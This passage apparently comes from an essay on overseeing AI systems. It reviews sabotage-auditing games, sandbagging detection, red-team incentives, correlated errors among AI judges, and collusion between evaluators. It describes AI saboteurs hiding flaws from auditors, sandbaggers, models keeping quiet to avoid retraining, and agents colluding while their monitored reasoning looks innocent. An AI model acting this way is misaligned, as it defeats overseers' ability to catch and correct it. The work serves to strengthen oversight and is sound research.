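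The largest of these games with human auditors involved auditing research rather than models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then, standing in for a future AI saboteur, produce 12 sabotaged versions with 33 planted flaws in total. Twenty-five auditors conducted 104 audits of 90 minutes each. They could see the full record of the work, use AI assistants and rerun experiments, and they knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

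The area under the auditors' ROC curve was 0.59, which is not significantly better than guessing. Auditors who flagged every project they thought at least 54% likely to be sabotaged would have caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% would have raised these rates to 82% and 73%. If 10 of 1,000 projects were sabotaged, auditors using the 54% threshold would miss about 5 and raise about 307 false alarms, while those using the 30% threshold would miss about 2 and raise about 723. More caution does little for an overseer whose auditors can barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones.

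The best AI auditors probably did somewhat better than people. Claude Fable 5.1 had an area of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the planted flaws, compared with 17% for the human auditors. There were only ten experiments, so the lead could be due to chance. Finding one flaw also did not reliably predict finding the others. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly did, but none noticed either of the other two major flaws.

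### Where the incentives fall short

A red team that earns a fee for each working attack has a reason to look for easy ones. If a variation on a known attack takes an hour and a new kind of attack takes 20, the red team earns 20 times as much by submitting variations. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the attacker had to change tactics as the defender learned to resist them. Fixing each flaw promptly and paying only for attacks on the latest version would give a human red team the same incentive to vary its attacks.

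An overseer can also reward variety directly, though rewarding new wording doesn't work well because an attacker can rephrase the same idea indefinitely. Yu and colleagues instead sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. The attacker earns the largest bonus for an attack in the emptiest of the 120 cells, and half the usual bonus if the attack fails. They report a broader range of attacks and a defender that handles unfamiliar ones better. But the attacker labels its own attacks, so it could gain by mislabelling them, and Yu and colleagues had to check the labels afterwards. A grid also covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

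A blue team is tempted to prepare for the attacks it already knows. The defender that Liu and colleagues trained alone, against a fixed set of attacks, quickly became almost perfect against that set but did worse than the self-play model on new attacks. Holding some attacks back for a second test, as Apollo did, helps only once, because the blue team has then seen them.

A defence can also lose old skills while it learns new ones. Yu and colleagues therefore keep a pool of earlier successful attacks and mix some into each round of training. If an attack has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, they estimate its chance of success as

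(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

An attack enters the pool after one success, with an estimated success rate of 2/3. One refusal lowers the estimate to 1/2, but the attack stays in the pool in case the refusal was lucky. A second refusal lowers it to 2/5, which is low enough to drop the attack. The counts of successes and refusals also shrink over time, because older results are weaker evidence about the current defender.

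The hardest problem is what to conclude when a red team or an auditor finds nothing. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would find such an objective 58% of the time, the success rate of the best investigator in *AuditBench*, the chance only falls to about 9.5%, even if such audits never raise false alarms. With the default success rate of 35.5%, the chance falls to about 14%.

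Four independent audits with a 58% success rate would bring the chance below 1%, but real audits tend to miss the same things. In the sabotage game, humans audited each flaw nearly five times on average, and each audit had a 17% chance of fully identifying a given flaw. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find, about 41% would have escaped full identification, but 58% did. Even with every AI report added, 13 of the 33 flaws were never fully identified, including five major ones.

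A saboteur may also choose when to act. Shenoy and colleagues asked their saboteur to rate how easy each attack would be to catch. No auditor, human or AI, identified any part of the two attacks it rated hardest to catch. The average detection rate therefore overstates how often auditors would catch a saboteur that can wait for a good opportunity, although two attacks are very little evidence.

The main reply is that auditing games measure how much evidence a clean result provides. Without planted failures, an overseer would have no basis for choosing between 58% and 5% in the calculation above. But the planted failures have to resemble real ones, and nobody knows how closely they do. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than a model that sandbags of its own accord, because direct training meant the models didn't need to reason about sandbagging in writing.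 They also think a real sandbagger might resist retraining better than theirs did.

The blue team does not always need to determine whether a model is sandbagging. In the sandbagging game, retraining on one correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that test. Some innocent models improved too, which made retraining a poor way to detect sandbagging but does no harm when the aim is to learn what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retrain models this way before testing for dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The method needs a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

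## Evidence from science, courts and drug regulation

The overseer usually sets the rules for a red team and a blue team. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with rival theories instead design a test together and record in advance which results would count against each side. A neutral arbiter often runs the test and settles arguments about it.

### Rivals who agree on a test

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used this method on a puzzle about Linda, a woman who is bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Some people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and others estimated how many are "bank tellers and feminists". The second group gave higher estimates, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

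Daniel Kahneman thought people make the error because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig attributed it to the wording, because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. After the first experiment, Kahneman and Hertwig could each propose another. The table gives the average estimates.

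| Description | First experiment | Hertwig's follow-up | Kahneman's follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and last experiments, where people also estimated the size of unrelated groups, such as teachers. Hertwig's held in the middle one, where they judged a single description. Nobody had expected this pattern. Both men had also predicted that the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove the error, but it did not in the first experiment.

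Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people don't always judge by resemblance. They still disagreed about why the unrelated groups mattered. A later replication with 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found the error again in the Linda problem and no support for Hertwig's explanation.

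Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman first called the method new, but their *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges an earlier collaboration by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke. Under the 2001 protocol, the arbiter controls the data. If one rival stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and explain what happened, which most scientists would find embarrassing. An AI evaluator has no such reputation to protect, so an overseer would have to design its reward to penalize refusing a fair test. The other rules carry over more easily. For example, before anyone tests a code change, its proponent and opponent could each name the result that would count against them.

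Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), members of the Cogitate Consortium, applied the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to other regions. Integrated information theory links consciousness to a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters locate that network mainly at the back of the brain.

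Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and what would count as a pass or a fail. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures and symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. In the main analysis, 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded a response when an image appeared, but none recorded both bursts. Integrated information theory correctly predicted how long activity at the back of the brain would last, but incorrectly predicted that regions there would stay synchronised while the image was visible.

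Each theory therefore failed a test that its own supporters had accepted as fair. But the tests covered only each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, and supporters can revise those predictions while keeping the core of the theory. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and let each camp write its own interpretation.

There is little sign that either camp changed its mind. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests in monkeys and mice. This seems fairly typical of adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants in such projects. About 34% reported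 some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

But a judge doesn't need the rivals to agree. In both projects, the rivals committed to the test before they knew the result, so outsiders learned something that neither side would have volunteered in a debate.

### When no test can settle the question

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had no such test in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, and all the concerned participants were experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

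| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

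The gap between the two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

The project found that the groups disagreed more about timing than about whether AI would ever do serious harm. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI system with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, the answer should close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

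After eight weeks of discussion, the two groups would still give opposite advice to a judge who would take costly precautions against any risk above 1%. Opposed groups can also make the same mistake. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to a tournament by the same institute found that superforecasters and experts had both greatly underestimated near-term progress in AI.

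### Court procedure in the laboratory

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind began their experiments on court procedure with a 1972 study of whether adversarial presentation counteracts a judge's own bias. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) then studied how lawyers gather and present evidence before the judge decides. They had 104 first-year law students investigate a stabbing in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Each student bought facts with points, then chose which facts to show the judge.

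Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Lind and colleagues also controlled how many of the facts favoured each side. The table shows the share of facts favouring side A that reached the judge.

| Share of the facts found that favoured A | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan for A, neutral opponent | Two partisans |
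|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Two partisans gave a balanced picture only when the evidence was balanced. When the evidence favoured one side, they made the weaker side look stronger than the facts they had found justified. The partisan with the weaker case searched harder, buying about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. Partisans with balanced or favourable evidence searched no harder than neutral students. Together, the two partisans showed the judge no more facts than two neutral lawyers did.

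Lind and colleagues see a possible advantage in this tilt towards the weaker side. If the facts are split 50–50 but the lawyers happen to find a 25–75 split, the 36–64 split that reaches the judge is closer to the truth. But if 25–75 is the true split, the tilt misleads the judge. A judge who gets a neutral summary and knows how many facts it covers can allow for a small sample without help from partisans. The experiment measured the evidence that reached the judge, not the verdicts, so it can't show which procedure leads to fewer errors.

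In the middle column, the partisan's client gained every time, which should worry anyone who pairs a persuasive AI agent with a neutral reviewer. With two partisans, the bias would usually work against approval. Most of the evidence favours approval for the 990 harmless changes in the running example, so the opponent would usually have the weaker case and search harder. Opposition would then work partly like caution, reducing misses but adding false alarms. This difference in effort may not carry over to AI evaluators, because the students had to pay for each fact, while a language model has no incentive to search less unless the overseer limits its computing budget or charges it for computing.

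Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, later tested Shin's prediction that the two procedures treat silence differently, using cases in which the decisive facts stay hidden. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) let participants choose how much care to take, whether to settle and how much to spend on litigation. Under the inquisitorial procedure, participants spent less on litigation and settled less often, and harm tended to be better deterred. The lower spending fits Tullock's complaint that opposed parties waste money. Deterrence matters for an overseer only if training gives the agent a reason to avoid rejection.

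Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects consistently prefer the adversarial procedure, whatever procedure their own country uses. That may be a good reason to use it for human litigants, who have to live with the verdict, but their preference is not evidence that the procedure is accurate.

### Experts who lean towards their client

The law students knew they were arguing for a client, but expert witnesses are supposed to give the same opinion whoever hires them. In 2013 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether they do. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

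Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), the lean was stronger on a psychopathy checklist with items such as whether the offender is "glib". On the other scale, which leaves less to judgement, the gap was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

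The same lean appears in real trials. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* describes a study of trials of sexually violent offenders in which experts on opposite sides scored the same person on the checklist. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and the differences consistently favoured the side that had hired them. Lawyers in these trials may pick experts who already lean their way, but the experiment rules out that explanation because the researchers chose each expert's side.

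Professional norms don't seem to stop forensic experts from favoring the side that hires them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says that most people in the field try to be objective and that not every expert showed this bias. The experts were also poor judges of their own bias. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that older experts suspected younger ones of bias, newcomers suspected experienced experts, and public employees suspected private practitioners.

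Bias toward one's own side can also develop quickly. Spamann (2024) found that law students overrated their own side's case after 40 minutes or less, and a simple intervention didn't correct this. An earlier study had found the same bias at the end of a moot court competition on which the median student had spent more than 30 hours.

Opposite biases cancel only if they are equally large, and a court has little way of knowing whether they are. An overseer of AI evaluators can check more easily by giving the same model the same case in two fresh conversations, naming a different client in each, and measuring how much its answers differ. Murrie and colleagues had to deceive people to make this comparison, which works only while nobody suspects. The overseer can also apply the lesson about scoring by giving evaluators specific questions that leave little room for interpretation.

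Relying on an AI equivalent of professional norms would be unwise. When Kenton and colleagues told a critic to be an honest broker, the reward for winning overrode the instruction. The forensic experts leaned towards the side they believed had hired them, even though their fee did not depend on the score.

### Drug approval and blame

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works much like a single cautious checker. A company submits its trial results, and the agency rejects the drug unless the evidence is strong enough. Approving a useless or harmful drug is a miss, which statisticians call a Type I error. Rejecting a drug that works is a false alarm, or Type II error.

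FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA suffers more from approving a bad drug than from rejecting or delaying a good one, because newspapers can name the victims of a bad approval. Nobody can say which patients a rejected or delayed drug would have saved. A 2016 paper from the Mercatus Center also argues that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious. Both organisations favour lighter regulation, and neither publication measures how much blame affects the agency's decisions.

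This kind of blame would bias the regulator towards rejection. If the right threshold for rejecting a drug were a 1% chance of harm, a regulator who expected ten times as much blame for approving a harmful drug as the harm justifies would set the threshold at about 0.1%.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimated how strict the standard for approving a drug should be. A typical trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one about an 80% chance. They say medicine took these figures from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm. They instead used US data on how much harm each disease does to look for the standard that minimises total expected harm to patients, including those who receive an ineffective drug during the trial.

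The second column of the table gives their estimates for four diseases. The last two columns come from a simpler calculation that assumes half the drugs tested work and keeps every trial at the size that gives the usual 80% power.

| Disease | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug | Effective drugs rejected | Harm from a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1% | 0.1 |
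| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 3% | 0.3 |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% | 8% | 1 |
| *Usual standard, any disease* | 2.5% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 29% | 11 |

In this calculation, the usual standard suits a disease for which a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. It is too lax for prostate cancer and far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where only about 1% of patients with the most advanced form survive five years and an ineffective drug does comparatively little harm.

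Fear of blame can't be the whole problem, since it would not make the standard too lax for any disease. A bigger problem is that one standard covers diseases with very different stakes. The FDA has faster procedures for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no indication that these use a different statistical threshold.

The estimates depend heavily on how much harm the analyst assigns to each error, and Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that patients, companies and regulators will disagree about that. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), also bases these harm values on the disease data.

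The FDA now has draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the guidance for treating this evidence as information from before the study rather than as personal belief. Using earlier evidence better can improve estimates of whether a drug works, but someone must still decide how bad each error is.

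An overseer can apply the same reasoning to AI evaluators. A checker could use a strict threshold for commands that delete customer records and a loose one for changes to a help page. Montazerhodjat and Lo also argue that a trial should be larger when more patients will depend on its result. A checker could likewise raise its ROC curve by using more compute on code that millions of people will run.

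An AI evaluator, however, may be blamed more for false alarms than for misses. A programmer notices at once when a checker blocks a harmless command, while a well-hidden vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. If the developer, wanting to keep customers, retrains the checker mainly on their complaints, it will become more lenient, even if misses do far more harm. The developer could plant known faults, as red teams do, and weigh the number the checker misses against the complaints.

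## Shared errors, collusion and rules for combining verdicts

An overseer with two evaluators needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful code changes and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, like the lenient checker described earlier. An either-rejects rule blocks a change if at least one checker objects, while a both-must-object rule blocks it only if both do.

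### One objection or two

If the checkers' errors are independent, the either-rejects rule approves a harmful change only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But a harmless change has to get past both checkers, so false alarms nearly double, to 9.75%. Under the both-must-object rule, misses rise to 19% and false alarms fall to 0.25%.

Errors are seldom independent, because a change that fools one checker is more likely to fool the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two evaluators both make an error as

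*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of harmful changes. The either-rejects rule then raises false alarms on about 7.4% of harmless ones, because the two checkers more often object to the same change.

The table applies these rates to the 1,000 code changes.

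| Rule | Misses, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1 | 49.5 | 148.5 | 1,049.5 |
| Either rejects, independent errors | 0.1 | 96.5 | 106.4 | 196.5 |
| Either rejects, correlation 0.5 | 0.55 | 73.0 | 127.5 | 623.0 |
| Both must object, independent errors | 1.9 | 2.5 | 190.6 | 1,902.5 |
| Both must object, correlation 0.5 | 1.45 | 26.0 | 169.5 | 1,476.0 |

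Giving the second checker a veto adds about 52 false alarms for every miss it prevents. The either-rejects rule is therefore better than one checker if a miss is more than about 52 times as bad as a false alarm, and the both-must-object rule is better if it is less. Correlation between the checkers' errors shrinks the benefit and the harm in proportion, so it changes how much the second checker helps but not this break-even point. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the overseer could instead use one checker at the strict setting, whose errors would do as much harm as 398 false alarms. Two lenient checkers do better than that only if their errors have a correlation below about 0.24.

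The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their terms, a project in a hierarchy needs approval at every level, while a project in a polyarchy needs approval from only one unit. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones, so it is suited to cases when bad projects are common or very costly. In the code example, if 50 of the 1,000 changes were harmful instead of 10, the break-even point would fall from 52 to about 10.

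With three checkers, the overseer can also follow the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, misses fall to 2.8% and false alarms to 0.7%, both lower than with one checker. If the three instead share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5, the rates are 6.4% and 2.9%, and half the improvement is lost.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

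Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give to each answer. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Language models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

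*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected from random guessing.

Newer models haven't escaped the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth is roughly

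*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which comes to 2.2 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case, and when they were unanimous they were right only 91% of the time. The correct answer here was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the questions included many on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

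Other panels have done little better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth only 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges of product labels were worth 2.6, although the panel still did better than any of its members. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The models' errors would probably be less correlated in code review, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

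Pairwise correlations can also make a large panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) shows that estimates based on them tend to understate the share of questions on which every model fails and no voting rule can help. The underestimate grows with the size of the panel.

Taking the second evaluator from a different model family, as is usually advised, can lower the correlation between evaluators without much reducing the errors they share. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect on shared errors in 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only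 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest depends on how often each evaluator is wrong. An overseer may therefore gain nothing by choosing a less accurate checker because it comes from a different family.

*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested the advice on actual reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, and 150 errors were planted in them. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so using a more capable reviewer may explain the gain just as well as using a different one. A cheaper model from another developer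 did no better on its own than the original model. These percentages also leave out false alarms, which add up too when the overseer combines two reviewers' objections.

An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both evaluators about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both evaluators accept both claims, they must share an error. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could show without labels that at least 2% to 11% were. The test can't detect cases where both evaluators accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

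### Opposed goals with the same blind spots

An opponent has a reason to look for flaws, but it can't report a flaw it doesn't recognise. Suppose the proponent and the opponent are copies of one model that has never learned that a certain library function leaks passwords. The proponent uses the function in good faith, the opponent searches hard and finds nothing, and the judge receives no objection. Rewarding the opponent more for a win won't help unless it leads the opponent to find evidence of the leak.

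Models seem especially likely to miss their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images, then judge all six models' wrong answers without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of another model's errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own comparable errors.

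When the same model solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, it repeated the error or made a compatible one 79% of the time. A narrower check worked better. The model first identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A fresh session then reported on that detail without knowing either answer, and the verdict had to follow from the report. Compared with the best method that only hid the answer, this check cut acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points. It also improved balanced accuracy, which counts errors on right and wrong answers equally, so the gain didn't come just from a stricter threshold.

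*VeriHarness* (2026) gives similar reasons why a model can usefully check its own work. A checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source that wasn't used in the original attempt, or follow a list of past failures. For code, that means giving the opponent tests to run and documentation to read, so it has evidence the other copy of the model didn't use.

Evaluators should probably also record their verdicts before they talk. In *Who Convinced Whom* (2026), three language models discussed questions over several rounds. All three agreed on a wrong answer consistently more often after discussion than after the same number of rounds reflecting alone, and discussion was little more accurate than a vote taken at the start. These models were not opponents, but an opponent that is persuaded to accept a wrong answer would also leave the judge with a false consensus.

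### When opponents stop competing

Collusion looks the same to the judge as a shared blind spot, since in both cases neither evaluator objects to the error. But colluding evaluators could have objected and had a reason not to.

Two opponents with zero-sum rewards gain nothing by colluding, but the game is no longer zero-sum if effort also lowers each side's reward. Suppose each evaluator's reward is its chance of winning, minus 0.1 if it searches the code. If both search, or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one searches, it wins 80% of the time. Both would therefore gain by agreeing not to search, since each would get 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it gets when both search.

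| | Opponent searches | Opponent doesn't search |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent searches | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Proponent doesn't search | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In a single case, each evaluator does better by searching, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither searched. If they meet repeatedly and can see whether the other searched, they can agree not to search, and each can threaten to search in every later case if the other breaks the agreement. The agreement is stable as long as the chance that they meet again is at least two-thirds. The judge would still hear two sides but learn very little from either. Changing the pairings at random, or wiping the evaluators' memory between cases, removes the threat that sustains the agreement.

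Opponents may also share an interest that the rewards don't cover. For example, if two copies of a model both behaved as if they wanted to avoid retraining, they might both keep quiet about a flaw that would lead to it.

### When a checker sides with the agent

A single checker can collude with the agent it checks, even though it has no opponent to collude with. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) modelled this problem for a company with a supervisor and a worker. A University of Oslo lecture, *Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation*, gives a short version in which a company wants a job done. The worker knows whether the job will cost them 0 or 1, but the company knows only that both are equally likely. To be sure of getting the job done, the company has to offer 1.

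Now suppose a supervisor can find proof that a job is cheap for 60% of cheap jobs, or 30% of all jobs. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't forge it. Each proof saves the company 1, because it doesn't have to pay the worker for a cost that doesn't exist. The worker would therefore pay up to 1 to keep the proof hidden. If half of a bribe's value is lost, perhaps because the bribe has to be secret, the supervisor would get at most 0.5. The company can match that by paying the supervisor 0.5 for each proof. These payments cost an average of 0.15 per job, half of the 0.3 that the proofs save. If bribes lost none of their value, the payments would use up the whole saving.

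Harsher penalties for the worker don't solve the problem of collusion. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer the auditor a larger bribe. They also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with honest but expensive external auditors.

The model applies only partly to AI systems. A reward in training is a number, so the overseer can set the reward for a catch as high as it likes without spending anything. It is harder to know what the agent could offer the checker. If two models swap roles between tasks, for example, one may review the other leniently in return for the same treatment later. A very high reward for catches is also safe only if the checker can't invent them, which is why Tirole's supervisor needs proof that nobody can forge.

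Some evidence suggests that AI agents can collude in markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tests in which warning agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion, but only slightly. In one case, an agent whose prompt hinted at collusion colluded more after being told that its thoughts would be monitored, and its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before. The prompts encouraged some of the collusion, and the agents were setting prices rather than reviewing code, so the tests don't show how often evaluators would collude unprompted.

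### Conditions that make collusion harder

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can avoid collusion even among systems far more capable than people. His argument depends on six conditions.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
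| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | Systems lack shared knowledge of them |

Drexler adds that the conditions on the right are often practical anyway. A designer who wants good answers will use several systems to propose them and several critics to attack them, and will give each only the information it needs.

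Debate fits this list rather badly. Its two participants each hear everything the other says and may argue for many rounds. Following the list would mean using more critics, who report separately and don't reply to one another, but that would remove the exchange of arguments that debate depends on.

Diversity is also harder to get than the list implies. The measured correlations show that models from different developers still share many mistakes. Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating, because limiting their channels wouldn't stop each copy from predicting what the others will do based on what it would do itself.

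A rule that one defector is enough also increases false alarms. If any of ten independent critics could block a change, and each raised false alarms on 5% of harmless changes, the group would block about 40% of harmless changes. Someone would then have to decide which objections are sound, so the system would again depend on a judge with limited skill. Drexler's argument is more convincing when an objection is easy to verify, such as a claim that a program crashes on a given input, than when the judge can only compare two plausible stories.

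### When one side is stronger

Two evaluators that make independent errors and don't collude can still mislead the judge if one argues better than the other. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict 95% of the time when the stronger evaluator argues for it, but only 55% of the time when the weaker one does. If each evaluator is equally likely to argue for the right verdict, a quarter of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

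The overseer can run each debate twice, with the models swapping sides, and approve a change only if the case for approval wins both times. If the two verdicts are independent, the overseer approves a harmful change only 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2%, of the time. But it also rejects 48% of harmless changes, because a harmless change has to win even when the weaker model argues for it. Sending split verdicts to a person would avoid most of those false alarms, but the person would have to read nearly half the cases. Swapping sides also shows the overseer how unequal the models are, because a model that wins from both sides is probably winning on skill.

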